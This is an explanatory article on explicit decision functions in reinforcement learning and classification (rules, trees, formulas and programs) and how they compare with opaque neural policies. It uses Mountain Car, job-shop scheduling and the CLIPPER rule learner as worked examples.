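# Models that output explicit decision functions, and how they compare with opaque policies

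## Decision functions, decision boundaries and policies

A decision function is a rule that takes measured quantities and returns a decision. A bank's lending rule takes an applicant's income and debts and returns "approve" or "refuse". A thermostat takes a temperature and switches the heating on or off. Machine learning systems also contain decision functions, but many compute each decision inside a neural network, using thousands or billions of numerical weights that no person chose. Some researchers instead want a learned system to produce a decision function that a person can write down as a list of rules, a tree of yes-or-no questions, a formula or a short program. A function in one of these forms is an *explicit decision function*.

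Much of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The system learns a *policy*, a decision function that it applies repeatedly, with each action affecting the next input. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers on making such systems understandable, and counted 54 that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable copy to an opaque one. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, argued that the experts who run industrial machines such as wind and gas turbines are more likely to deploy a learned controller if they can understand it.

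### Input values, boundaries and returns

The *input values* of a decision function are the numbers or categories it works from, such as position, speed or income. The term does not refer to moral values, to the *value function* of reinforcement learning, which estimates how much reward a system can expect from a given situation onwards, or to Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs.

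Many decision functions choose between two options by computing a score s(x) from the inputs x and comparing it with a threshold t. If s(x) is above t, the function returns one decision, and otherwise it returns the other. The *decision boundary*, where the decision switches, is the set of inputs for which s(x) = t. It is a line or curve when there are two inputs and a surface when there are three. The boundary and the decision on each side of it determine the whole function, except for what happens exactly on the boundary. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses this idea in a method that looks for states where a trained network's choice of action is uncertain, labels each one with the action the network picks there, and fits decision trees and linear models to those points.

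Unlike a one-off decision, a policy is applied repeatedly, and its actions can affect its later inputs. A bank's refusal of one applicant does not change the next applicant's income, but a policy that steers a car too far left will next receive input from a car that is too far left. Small differences between two policies can therefore grow or cancel out over many steps.

To compare policies, researchers add up rewards. The *return* of an episode (one run from start to finish) is

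return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Setting γ to 1 counts every reward equally. The value function is a forecast of this sum. In its action-value form, Q(state, action), it estimates the return from taking one action now and following the policy afterwards, and a system can act by picking whichever action has the highest Q. With two actions, the difference between their Q numbers is itself a score with a threshold of zero. So a value function does imply a decision boundary, though a reader has to work out where it lies.

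### The Mountain Car task

A small, old test problem makes these ideas concrete. In Mountain Car, a car sits in a valley and must reach a flag on top of the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up. The standard version is Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, from a widely used library of test environments. A policy receives two input values: position, from −1.2 to 0.6, and velocity, from −0.07 to 0.07. It returns one of three actions, which are 0 (push left), 1 (don't push) and 2 (push right). The simulator then updates the car:

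    new velocity = velocity + (action − 1) × 0.001 − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)
    new position = position + new velocity

Each episode starts near the bottom of the valley, at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4, with velocity zero. Every step gives a reward of −1. The episode ends when the car reaches the flag at position 0.5 or after 200 steps. With γ = 1, the return is minus the number of steps, so a policy that never reaches the flag scores −200.

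The engine adds 0.001 to the velocity per step and gravity can subtract as much as 0.0025, so driving right all the time fails. A simple rule that succeeds is "push in the direction of motion". Its score is the velocity, regardless of position, and its threshold is zero, so its decision boundary is the line velocity = 0.

Suppose the car is at position −0.3 and rolling left at velocity −0.02. The score is −0.02, which is below zero, so the rule returns "push left", away from the flag. The push changes the velocity by −0.001, and gravity changes it by another −0.00155, since cos(−0.9) is about 0.62. The new velocity is about −0.0226 and the new position about −0.3226. A push to the right would have given a velocity of about −0.0206, leaving the car less speed to climb the left slope. A force along the direction of motion always adds energy, so under this rule the car swings higher on each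 pass until it clears the hill.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, tested the hand-written rule. Its mean return over 100 episodes was −119.5, so a climb took about 120 steps, and in a longer test it reached the flag in all 1,024 episodes. Kundu also had a trained network that pushed right on every step. This policy, a constant function with no decision boundary, reached the flag in none of the 1,024 episodes. Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2023), in *A Genetic Fuzzy System for Interpretable and Parsimonious Reinforcement Learning Policies*, computed a near-optimal policy for a version without the "don't push" action, and its mean return was −96. The one-line rule thus takes roughly two dozen more steps per episode than that policy, presumably because it doesn't use position.

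### The same boundary inside a network

A neural network can compute exactly this rule without it being obvious at a glance. Kundu's Mountain Car networks have two inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units each and three outputs, one per action, for a total of 4,547 weights. The action with the largest output is chosen. In several of these networks, which a language model had edited by hand without any training, the decision runs through a single path. One unit in the first layer computes tanh(1000 × velocity), where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A unit in the second layer multiplies the result by 10 and applies tanh again to give h. The output layer then computes three scores: −kh for left, 0 for no push and +kh for right, where k is a large constant.

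At velocity −0.02, the first unit computes tanh(−20), which is −1 to many decimal places, and the second unit also gives about −1. The scores are +k, 0 and −k, so the car pushes left. At velocity +0.0001, the first unit gives about 0.1 and the second about 0.76, so the car pushes right. The action switches from left to right at velocity zero, as in the written rule.

However, nothing in the weights looks like "velocity = 0". In the best of these networks, the edit changed 1.5% of the weights, around 70 numbers, and left the rest of a failed policy in place, overridden by a margin of 100. A reader would have to find the path that determines the output and then establish that the remaining units never override it. The layout of the numbers doesn't help, because shuffling the hidden units along with their connections leaves the function unchanged, and a layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ possible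 orderings.

A network's weights can hold clues about its task. When Kundu asked Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, to name the task from the weights of a Mountain Car network with some dummy inputs added, it succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts, because one input had weights of up to ±17 while the other inputs' weights were at most 0.8. An input with such large weights probably takes very small values, as velocity does here. But knowing which input matters does not tell a reader where the decision switches. An *opaque policy* is one whose weights give a reader no usable account of when it takes each action, and how opaque it is depends partly on the reader and the tools.

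The edited networks also show that the action chosen on the decision boundary itself can affect performance. The rule "push in the direction of motion" doesn't specify an action at zero velocity, where every episode starts. In four of the five edited networks, the outputs tie at zero velocity and the software breaks the tie in favour of left. The fifth pushes right from rest. All five have the same decision boundary and differ only in the action they take on it, but starting to the left takes about 11 more steps on average. In one episode out of 1,024, it sent the car into the left-hand wall and the episode ran out of time.

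### The forms a written function can take

The rule could also be a formula. Hein and colleagues searched for short equations on a version of the task where the action is any force between −1 and 1, and one solution was force = velocity. On their scale, which counts the symbols in an equation and weights them by type, this has a complexity of 1. Their neural policy, a smaller network than Kundu's, would have a complexity of 1,581 if written out as an equation. The longer equations they found reached the top in fewer steps than force = velocity did.

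The table gives an example of each of the common forms. The thresholds are illustrative and nobody has tuned them.

| Form | Example for Mountain Car | Decision boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Linear threshold | Push right if 20 × velocity + position > −0.5, otherwise left | One straight line, at any slant |
| Rule list | If velocity > 0, push right; else if position < −1.1, push right; else push left | Pieces parallel to the axes, when each condition tests one input |
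| Decision tree, one-variable tests | Velocity > 0? Yes: right. No: position < −1.1? Yes: right. No: left | Pieces parallel to the axes |
| Decision tree, weighted-sum tests | 20 × velocity + position > −0.5? Yes: right. No: velocity − position > 1.1? Yes: right. No: left | Pieces of slanted line |
| Additive model | Push right if f(velocity) + g(position) > 0, where f and g are curves on a chart | A curve |
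| Formula | Force = velocity | The force changes sign at velocity = 0 |
| Program | If velocity is 0, repeat the last push; otherwise push the way the car is moving | Can shift with what the program has stored |

The forms overlap. The rule list and the one-variable tree in the table are the same function, and a tree with a single weighted-sum test is a linear threshold. Only the program needs memory, because its action at velocity zero depends on earlier events as well as the current inputs. In some variants, several rules apply at once. Bishop and colleagues use "fuzzy" rules, whose conditions can hold to a degree (a position can be partly "low" and partly "medium"), and a vote among the rules determines the action.

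The form of a decision function affects how simply it can express a given boundary. A tree that tests one variable at a time can only approximate a slanted line with a staircase, and each step needs another test. Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020) criticised ordinary trees for this in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, and allowed curved tests instead. Their Mountain Car policy has only two tests. The first sends the car left unless |0.96 − 0.63/x² + 0.28/v − 0.22xv| ≤ 0.36, where x and v are rescaled position and velocity, and the second separates pushing right from not pushing. This policy is explicit, and anyone with a calculator can check what it does in a given state, but it may not help a person picture how the car will move.

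Ordinary trees have the opposite problem, which is length. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied a neural Mountain Car policy into a one-variable tree. The tree performed almost as well as the network, averaging −102 against −101, but trees for this task grew to as many as 340 leaves (end points, each with an action). The rule "push in the direction of motion" needs only two leaves. The other 338 save about 17 steps per episode, if the two test set-ups are comparable. Bishop's near-optimal policy is more extreme. It came from a table with 1,000 divisions for each input, which gives a million entries, all in plain numbers.

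Very short functions can also score well. *BASIL* (2025) reports a list of five rules, with seven conditions in total, that averaged −88.7. This beats Bishop's near-optimal −96, but it comes from a single trial run, so lucky starting positions or a difference in set-up probably account for part of the gap. The result is still adequate evidence that a handful of rules can solve the task.

Even a short function can be misread if the reader forgets the units. For CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, one of Kundu's networks implements a linear threshold with the score 1.0 × cart position + 1.7 × cart velocity + 19 × pole angle + 3.5 × pole angular velocity. The angle's coefficient is 19 times the position's, but its maximum contribution is less than twice as large, about 4.0 compared with 2.4, because an episode ends once the angle passes 0.21 radians or the position passes 2.4.

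### Acting, writing a function that acts, and describing

Three arrangements are easy to confuse, since all of them can involve the same network and the same few lines of text.

In the simplest setup, a network takes in the input values, outputs an action such as "push left", and repeats this at the next step. There is no separate representation of the policy whose faithfulness could be questioned. People mostly have to run the policy to find out how well it performs and how it will behave in situations nobody has tried.

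A model can also output a function that then chooses the actions. The model that produces the function is the *generator*, which might be a search procedure or a language model that writes code. Once the generator has finished, the car needs only the function. The function a person reads is the same one that drives the car, so the car's behaviour matches the text unless the software that runs it has bugs. A comment in the code can still misstate what the code does, and a reader can still misjudge the consequences 100 steps later. The guarantee also covers only the function. The generator may be as opaque as any other network, and if it produces a new function for every input, reading one function gives no assurance about the next. If the position comes from a second network that interprets camera images, the rule is readable but one of its inputs is not.

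A model can output a function that is not explicit. The language model in Kundu's experiment, for example, output complete decision functions as network weights.

In the remaining arrangement, a rule, tree or sentence is meant to describe what a network does, but the network still acts by itself. The central question is then whether the description is faithful to the network. If the description of a network that drives a car is wrong, the car drives exactly as before, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake. A language model's statement of the factors behind its own answers is also a description of this kind.

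The same explicit policy can serve as a description of a network or as the controller itself. The two-test policy that Dhebar and colleagues found is a copy of a trained network, but it picks a different action from that network in about 8.1% of states. When used to control the car, it reaches the flag in 99.8% of episodes. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants the car up the hill, but it would matter to someone who had tested the original network thoroughly and hoped to rely on those tests, because they do not carry over to a policy that acts differently. Dhebar and colleagues also present the copy as an explanation of how the network works, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports, because they fitted the copy to the network's choices and many different internal computations could produce the same choices.

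The field's usual terms do not mark this difference. Saulières separates "inherently understandable" policies from surrogate models, which are readable policies that imitate an opaque one. That division is based on where the readable policy came from and does not specify which of the two policies is in control afterwards. A paper on "interpretable policies" may therefore offer either a replacement for the opaque policy or an explanation of it.

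## Learning an explicit function directly from reward

A system can learn a readable policy by trying written functions and keeping those that collect the most reward, without first needing a network that chooses actions. The difficulty is choosing which function to try next. In a neural network, a small change to one weight changes the action probabilities slightly, so the training software can calculate which direction of change would raise the return (the *gradient*) and adjust every weight slightly in that direction.

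Written functions rarely provide a gradient to guide learning, because there is nothing between two symbols to indicate which is better. For example, changing one symbol in the Mountain Car formula force = velocity can turn it into force = position. A force that depends only on position adds no energy over a full swing, so the car rocks near the bottom of the valley and never climbs out.

Numbers inside a rule can vary smoothly, but this is of limited help in learning. Suppose a rule pushes right above velocity 0.010, and the nearest velocities the car passes through are 0.008 and 0.013. Raising the threshold to 0.011 changes nothing, while raising it to 0.014 changes the action at 0.013. The slope of the reward with respect to the threshold is therefore zero almost everywhere, with jumps where an action changes.

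### Evolving formulas

*Genetic programming* needs no gradient because it only compares finished formulas. Hein and colleagues used it in 2017 to find their Mountain Car equations. They worked from recordings of a system instead of live trial and error, since trying out a bad policy on industrial equipment can be expensive. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Fit neural networks to the recordings, so that they predict the next state from the current state and action. For Mountain Car, Hein and colleagues used 10,000 recorded steps of random driving.
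2. Generate random formulas (100 for Mountain Car) from the input values, constants, arithmetic and operations such as "if" and "greater than".
3. Run each formula in the predicted world from 1,000 starting states and average the returns.
4. Breed a new generation. The best of three randomly drawn formulas becomes a parent, and two parents swap parts. For example, "3 × velocity + position" and "velocity − 0.2" could exchange their last terms, giving "3 × velocity + 0.2" and "velocity − position". The software also nudges the constants in good formulas, simplifies some expressions and adds new random formulas, which make up 30% of each generation.
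5. Repeat for 1,000 generations and return the best formula found at each level of complexity.

That comes to about 100,000 formulas per run and, at 200 steps per start, up to 20 billion simulated steps. The search is wasteful, but the formulas take little compute to run and many can run in parallel.

For Mountain Car, formulas of complexity 5 or more had a median penalty of 41.8 in the predicted world, against 41.0 for a neural policy (lower is better). On a cart-pole task, ten separate runs found formulas that used the same inputs in nearly the same ratios, which suggests that the formulas reflect the task and not just chance.

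The neural policies did better than the formulas in the predicted world, but worse when Hein and colleagues ran both in the actual simulators. Median formulas of complexity 11 and above beat the neural policy on cart-pole. Formulas in the same complexity range also beat it on a simulated industrial plant, where the neural policy's complexity was 43,617. Hein and colleagues concluded that the neural policies had exploited errors in the predicted world, which short formulas were too simple to do. The reversal fits that explanation, though they tested only one neural policy per task.

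### Training a network to write formulas

In genetic programming, what the search has learned about good formulas is stored only in the surviving population. In *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021), Landajuela and colleagues instead trained a recurrent neural network to generate formulas one symbol at a time, choosing each symbol based on the earlier ones. They call the method *deep symbolic policy*.

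Suppose the network writes "velocity + position" in the order "+", "velocity", "position", and gives these symbols probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 as it reaches them. It then writes this formula with probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03. The software runs the formula in the environment and measures its return R. If R is better than usual, training raises all three probabilities, and otherwise it lowers them. In symbols, the update follows the average of

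R × ∇ log p(formula)

where p(formula) is the probability of writing the formula and ∇ means the gradient with respect to the generator's weights. The return itself needs no gradient. It can jump about wildly from one formula to the next, because only the probability of writing each formula has to change smoothly. Once the search is over, the formula with the highest return is the policy.

### Making trees and programs smooth

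A third approach changes the function so that it does have a gradient. Silva, Killian and colleagues did this for decision trees in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In a *differentiable decision tree*, each test returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of yes or no:

μ = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β·x − φ)))

Here β·x is a weighted sum of the inputs, φ is the threshold and α sets how abruptly the test switches. The tree evaluates both branches and mixes their outputs, giving weight μ to the "yes" branch and 1 − μ to the "no" branch.

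For example, a tree might have a single test on velocity, with threshold φ = 0 and α = 100. Its "yes" leaf pushes right with probability 0.9 and its "no" leaf with probability 0.1. At velocity 0.01, μ is about 0.73, so the tree pushes right with probability 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68. If the threshold moves to 0.005, μ drops to 0.62 and the probability to 0.60. An ordinary test would give 0.9 both times. Because the smooth tree's probabilities change with the threshold, training can move the threshold in the direction that makes high-return actions more likely.

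Silva and colleagues also compared learning methods for such trees, using a chain of four states where the best threshold is 2.5. When the tree's leaves held Q estimates (forecasts of the return from each action), the threshold could settle at five points, only one of them correct. When the leaves held action probabilities and training adjusted these directly, the threshold could settle only at about 2.465. The example is tiny, but it gave them a reason to train the policy rather than Q estimates.

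A smooth tree is still hard to read because every test weighs several inputs and every branch is always partly active. After training, Silva and colleagues keep only the most heavily weighted input in each test, divide the threshold by that weight, and keep one action per leaf. This can move the decision boundary a long way. For example, the linear rule "push right if 20 × velocity + position > −0.5" becomes "push right if velocity > −0.025", because velocity has the larger weight. If a car at position −0.5 is rolling left at velocity −0.01, the original rule pushes left but the converted rule pushes right. Such shifts are one reason a tree can lose performance when it is made discrete. Even so, the converted trees collected up to seven times the average reward of trees learned from batches of data.

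The structure of a program can also be made smooth. Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles*, considered programs made of nested if-then-else statements. At each point where a program could either end in a controller or branch again, their method keeps both options and mixes their outputs using trainable weights. Training alternates between the numbers inside the programs and the weights on the structures. The method then keeps the most heavily weighted structure and trains its numbers again. Because the method computes every possible program up to a depth limit, the amount of computation grows exponentially with depth. Qiu and Zhu mostly used a limit of six.

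The programs worked well on simulated robots. On a task where a two-legged runner must clear three hurdles, the program ended with an average of 3% of the initial distance to the goal remaining, compared with 43% for a neural policy combining the same skills. Programs that had to control the joints through weighted sums of the inputs ended with 57% remaining. The skills ("run forward" and "jump") were pretrained neural networks, so the program is readable as a plan for when to use each skill, but the movements remain opaque. The if-then-else tests also stay smooth in the finished program, so near a boundary it can blend two branches instead of choosing one.

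### Keeping the tree hard during training

Trees can also be trained without a smooth stand-in. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, used a method called SYMPOL to train ordinary trees, in which each test uses one input. When the tree acts, SYMPOL computes a continuous value for each test and rounds it to 0 or 1. When it calculates the gradient, it ignores the rounding, a technique called a *straight-through operator*.

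For example, at velocity 0.01 with a threshold of zero, the smooth number is about 0.5025. This rounds to 1, so the tree takes only the "yes" branch. The true slope of the rounded test is zero, but SYMPOL uses the slope of the smooth curve, which is about 0.25 here. SYMPOL chooses the input for each test in a similar way. Every input has a score, and the tree uses only the input with the highest score, but training adjusts all the scores. The resulting update is not the exact gradient of the return, but the tree that collects the reward during training is the same one a person will read, so it doesn't need to be converted afterwards.

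Training such a tree is unstable, because changing the top test can change the path that every state takes through the tree. To counter this, Marton and colleagues collected more experience between updates as training went on, up to 128 times the starting amount. They also kept a neural network as the *critic*, which estimates returns during training and never chooses an action.

On Mountain Car with continuous forces, SYMPOL's average return was 94, compared with 95 for a neural policy. The tree pushes in the direction of motion, like the hand-written rule, and uses position mainly to decide how hard to push, which saves fuel. On Lunar Lander, where a craft must touch down gently, the tree's average return was only −57, compared with 241 for the network. The trees averaged about 50 nodes after pruning, so some take a while to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026)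 emphasises that SYMPOL leaves the reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged. A team that already trains neural policies can therefore replace the network with a tree.

*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains hard trees differently, improving a tree step by step with the heuristics that standard software uses to fit trees to numerical data. The method performed about as well as VIPER, a well-known method that copies a trained network into a tree. In 4 of 17 environments, one of the tree methods beat the neural networks.

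### When a network is already a tree

Some neural networks can be converted into trees exactly, without approximation. A *ReLU* unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit tests whether its weighted sum is above zero. Once the results of all these tests are known, the network reduces to a single weighted sum of the original inputs.

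Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, turned this known connection into a way of learning policies. They give an example with two inputs, three hidden units and one output:

    unit 1 = −2.7x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 0.4
    unit 2 = 0.2x₁ + 2.0x₂ + 0.6
    unit 3 = 1.0x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2
    output = −2.0 × unit 1 − 2.4 × unit 2 + 1.2 × unit 3 + 1.4

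A unit with a negative sum contributes zero to the output. For x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5, the sums are −1.35, −0.3 and 1.75, so only unit 3 contributes. The output is 1.2 × (1.0x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2) + 1.4, which simplifies to 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84 and gives 3.5, the same as the network. The tree tests whether each sum is positive, one after another, and the simplified formula is in the leaf at the end of the path "no, no, yes". Orfanos and Lelis prove that the tree and the network agree on every input.

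The drawback is that the tree can be very large. A network with n hidden units becomes a tree of depth n with up to 2ⁿ paths, so three units give up to 8. A ReLU network with two layers of 64 units, the layout of Kundu's Mountain Car networks, would give up to 2¹²⁸ paths, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Most of these paths are impossible. With two inputs, the first layer's 64 tests are straight lines, which can cut a plane into at most 2,081 regions. That is still far too many to read, and the second layer divides the regions further. Each test also combines all the inputs in a weighted sum.

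Orfanos and Lelis therefore keep the network that chooses actions very small and use a large network only for the critic. On several control problems, the programs translated from these small networks were at least competitive with those from methods designed to search for programs, and often much better. The translation can't produce loops, though. A tree with 10³⁸ paths is also as explicit in form as one with eight, so writing a network as a tree helps a reader little unless the network was small to begin with.

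### Searching the space of programs

Loops matter for tasks such as "walk until you reach a wall". *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEAPS, a system that writes programs in Karel, a small language for steering a robot on a grid. Karel has loops, conditions, commands such as "move" and "turnLeft", and checks such as "frontIsClear".

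LEAPS first learns to turn a program into a list of numbers and back again, so that similar lists stand for programs that behave alike. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) explains that LEAPS samples its training programs from the grammar of the language, choosing each grammar rule with a set probability. For a new task, LEAPS picks lists of numbers, decodes them into programs, runs the programs and moves towards the lists whose programs earn more reward. It can reuse the same encoding for many tasks. Small changes to the numbers were meant to produce small changes in behaviour, which edits to program text often fail to do.

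*Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (Carvalho and Tjhia, 2024) showed that this hope was poorly founded. It found that neighbouring programs behave about as similarly in plain program text as in the learned maps. Search algorithms working on the text also clearly outperformed LEAPS and a related system called HPRL. On the learned maps, a search was more likely to get stuck at a program that no nearby change could improve. A single edit to the text can break a program, but enough edits are harmless or helpful that a simple search can make progress without any prior training.

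### A scheduling rule from 2026

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, applied direct search to factory scheduling. In a job shop, each job is a sequence of operations, and each operation needs a particular machine for a known time. The aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Factories often use simple dispatching rules to decide which job goes next, and the learned program chooses among five of them as the work proceeds. One program reads:

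    if 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0:
        use MWR
    else if −1.11 − 0.24·LD + 1.66·AM + 1.35·AO − 1.98·JD + 1.46·ST > 0:
        use LOR
    else:
        use SPT

MWR picks the job with the most processing time remaining, LOR the job with the fewest operations remaining, and SPT the job whose next operation is shortest. The five input values all lie between 0 and 1:

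- LD is the imbalance between machines: the highest machine load minus the lowest, divided by the highest.
- AM is the share of machines that are free.
- AO is the share of operations that are available to start.
- JD is the same kind of imbalance as LD, but for the processing time left in each job.
- ST is the same again for the lengths of the individual operations still to schedule.

Suppose the busiest machine has twice the load of the least busy (LD = 0.5), two of five machines are free (AM = 0.4) and 5 of 50 operations can start (AO = 0.1). The jobs have between 120 and 240 minutes left (JD = 0.5), and the remaining operations take between 30 and 60 minutes (ST = 0.5). The first score is

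1.00 + 0.395 − 0.336 + 0.12 − 0.42 − 0.92 = −0.161

This is below zero, so the program moves on to the second test. Its score is −0.691, so the program uses SPT, which favours short operations.

Raising the coefficient of LD in the first test from 0.79 to 1.20 increases the LD term from 0.395 to 0.6 and the score to 0.044, so the program switches to MWR. With the other four inputs held at these values, the LD threshold for passing the test falls from about 0.70 to about 0.46, and the decision changes for every state in between. The edit changes the score more when LD is larger, and not at all when the loads are equal. A reader can work this out on paper, but has to run the program to find out whether the schedule gets shorter.

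The search that found this program has two levels. At the outer level, Hu and colleagues randomly change parts of the best program so far, for example by replacing a branch or swapping one dispatching rule for another. At the inner level, they tune each new version's coefficients with *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick promising coefficients to try next. The only reward is the finishing time at the end of an episode, and the search uses no neural network at either level.

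The table shows results on four sets of standard test problems, as the percentage by which the finishing time exceeds the best known one.

| Jobs × machines | Best single dispatching rule | Neural network choosing among the rules | Learned program | Best neural scheduler compared | Conventional solver, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.71 | 16.96 | 9.14 | 6.50 | 0.02 |
| 30 × 20 | 23.44 | 20.83 | 14.87 | 12.70 | 2.80 |
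| 50 × 15 | 15.48 | 13.95 | 5.81 | 2.70 | 0.00 |
| 100 × 20 | 7.74 | 7.06 | 1.02 | 1.70 | 3.90 |

The most informative comparison is with the network, because it chooses among the same dispatching rules as the program and both had 10,000 training episodes. The program performs clearly better, and it trained in about 22 minutes on average, compared with 70 for the network. Hu and colleagues suggest that the network struggles to learn which decisions mattered because the reward arrives only at the end, while their search only has to compare finishing times. Even with 100 episodes, which took less than a minute on average, the programs beat the network on all four sets.

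Neural schedulers that build or improve whole schedules are stronger than the programs. At least one of them beat the programs on 13 of the 16 sets in the main comparison, and the programs did better only on three sets of large problems. Hu and colleagues trained a separate program for each problem and scored it on that same problem, so the percentages measure how well the search can fit a short rule to a known set of jobs. A factory that wanted to reuse one program for next week's orders would have to test it on those orders first.

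## Language models that write the decision function

Hu and colleagues' scheduling search changed branches of a program at random and used the score to tell good changes from bad ones. A language model that writes code can make more informed changes, because its training text covers feedback controllers, bouncing balls and who tends to earn a high salary. It can also read a record of a failure and propose a fix for it.

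The systems in this section share a loop:

1. A prompt describes the input values, the possible decisions and the goal, often with some examples.
2. The language model writes a function, usually in Python.
3. Ordinary software runs the function on labelled examples or in an environment, and computes a score.
4. The software sends back the score, along with error messages, mistakes or a recording of what happened.
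5. The model revises the function, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out. The software keeps the version with the best score.

The language model's weights stay fixed, and only the text of the function changes. After the loop ends, the function makes decisions without calling a language model, so running it takes little compute. The language model is still opaque, and nobody can tell from its weights why it set a threshold at 40 hours a week instead of 35.

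The format the loop requires determines whether the function is readable, regardless of who or what writes it. In Kundu's experiments from November 2026, a language model wrote the rule "push in the direction of motion" directly into the weights of several networks, where it is hard to find. A loop meant to produce explicit functions therefore has to require them, and several of the studies below forbid neural networks in the output.

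### CLIPPER: one rule per round

Classifiers are the simplest case because each decision is independent of the others. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a system that learns a set of rules, one per round. CLIPPER modifies SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999, by prompting a language model for each rule instead of searching systematically over conditions. The rest of the procedure is nearly the same, so the two are easy to compare.

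Both use *boosting*, a way of combining many weak rules. Every training example has a weight. After each round, the weight falls for examples the new rule gets right and rises for those it gets wrong, so the next rule is fitted mainly to the examples that earlier rules got wrong.

One of the published runs predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The training set has 250 people, and the weights in the run's log correspond to 60 high earners and 190 others. CLIPPER starts with a default score, which favours the more common answer:

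b = ½ ln((0.24 + ε) / (0.76 + ε)) ≈ −0.57

The two shares are 60/250 and 190/250. The small constant ε, which prevents division by zero, is 1/(2 × 250) = 0.002. CLIPPER then adjusts the example weights for this default, which gives each high earner a weight of about 0.0083 and each of the others about 0.0026. The two groups then have roughly equal total weight.

In each round, the language model receives up to 100 examples, and those with larger weights are more likely to be drawn. The model is prompted to write one rule that joins its conditions with "and" and picks out a cluster of high earners. In the version used here, the model can test up to six candidate rules. A tool applies each candidate to the full training set and returns p, the total weight of the high earners the rule covers, and q, the total weight of the other people it covers.

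In the first round the model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, began with married people who have at least a bachelor's degree. This covers 19 high earners and 10 others. Requiring 40 hours of work a week leaves 17 and 8, and requiring an age of at least 30 leaves 17 and 6. The model submitted the last version:

    if married and education level >= 13
       and hours per week >= 40 and age >= 30:
        vote for "over $50,000"

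Here p is 17 × 0.0083, or about 0.141, and q is 6 × 0.0026, or about 0.016. The strength of the rule's vote is

α = ½ ln((p + ε) / (q + ε)) = ½ ln(0.143 / 0.018) ≈ 1.04

A rule that covers only high earners would get a larger vote, and a rule that covers equal weights of both groups would get a vote of zero. CLIPPER now multiplies the weights of the 17 high earners by e^−1.04, or about 0.35, and the weights of the 6 others by e^1.04, or about 2.8. Everyone else's weight stays the same until CLIPPER rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

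The effect shows up after CLIPPER accepts one more rule. The model tested "married, degree, 40 hours" again, and the condition now covered a weight of 0.045 on the right side (p) and 0.057 on the wrong side (q). The model then tried married people in executive or managerial jobs who work at least 40 hours, with p = 0.055 and q = 0.022. CLIPPER still rejected this rule. It accepts a rule only if √p − √q, about 0.09 here, is larger than the same measure for a simple shift of the default score. The shift had the larger value, so CLIPPER changed the default instead.

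To classify a new person x, the finished function adds up the votes of the rules that cover that person:

F(x) = b + (sum of α over the rules that cover x)

The function predicts "over $50,000" if F(x) is above zero. If learning had stopped after the first rule, a married graduate aged 45 who works 45 hours a week would score −0.57 + 1.04 = 0.47, and the function would predict "over $50,000". If the same person worked 39 hours, no rule would apply and the score would be −0.57. The decision boundary for this person therefore lies at 40 hours. With more rules, the boundary depends on which rules apply to the same person, and a rule with a vote of 0.3 could not by itself overcome the default of −0.57.

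### How CLIPPER compares with ordinary rule search

Kumar and colleagues ran both systems on standard data sets about income, credit, customer loss, reoffending and similar topics. The table shows average error on seven of these data sets, with 1,200 training examples.

| Rule finder | What it works from in each round | Error |
|---|---|---|
| SLIPPER's search | 100 examples | 23.4% |
| CLIPPER | 100 examples | 22.5% |
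| SLIPPER's search | All 1,200 examples | 22.0% |
| CLIPPER with hints | 100 examples, plus the best single condition for each input | 21.7% |

With the same 100 examples per round, the language model wrote better rules than the search at all nine training sizes. Ordinary search can use more than 100 examples, but showing the language model 200 or 400 slightly raised its error on the data sets used for development, possibly because the model counts badly over long tables. The hints get around this by letting SLIPPER's search do the counting. With hints, CLIPPER beat the full search at eight of the nine sizes. At the largest, 2,000 examples, its error was 21.6%, compared with 21.3% for the full search.

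These gaps are small, and most of CLIPPER's advantage seems to come from the meaning of the input names. When Kumar and colleagues replaced names such as "marital-status" with codes such as "a01", the average error over eight data sets, with 250 training examples, rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. With the codes, the language model did worse than the full search of SLIPPER, the 1999 method, which doesn't use the names' meaning and had an average error of 23.1% on the same data.

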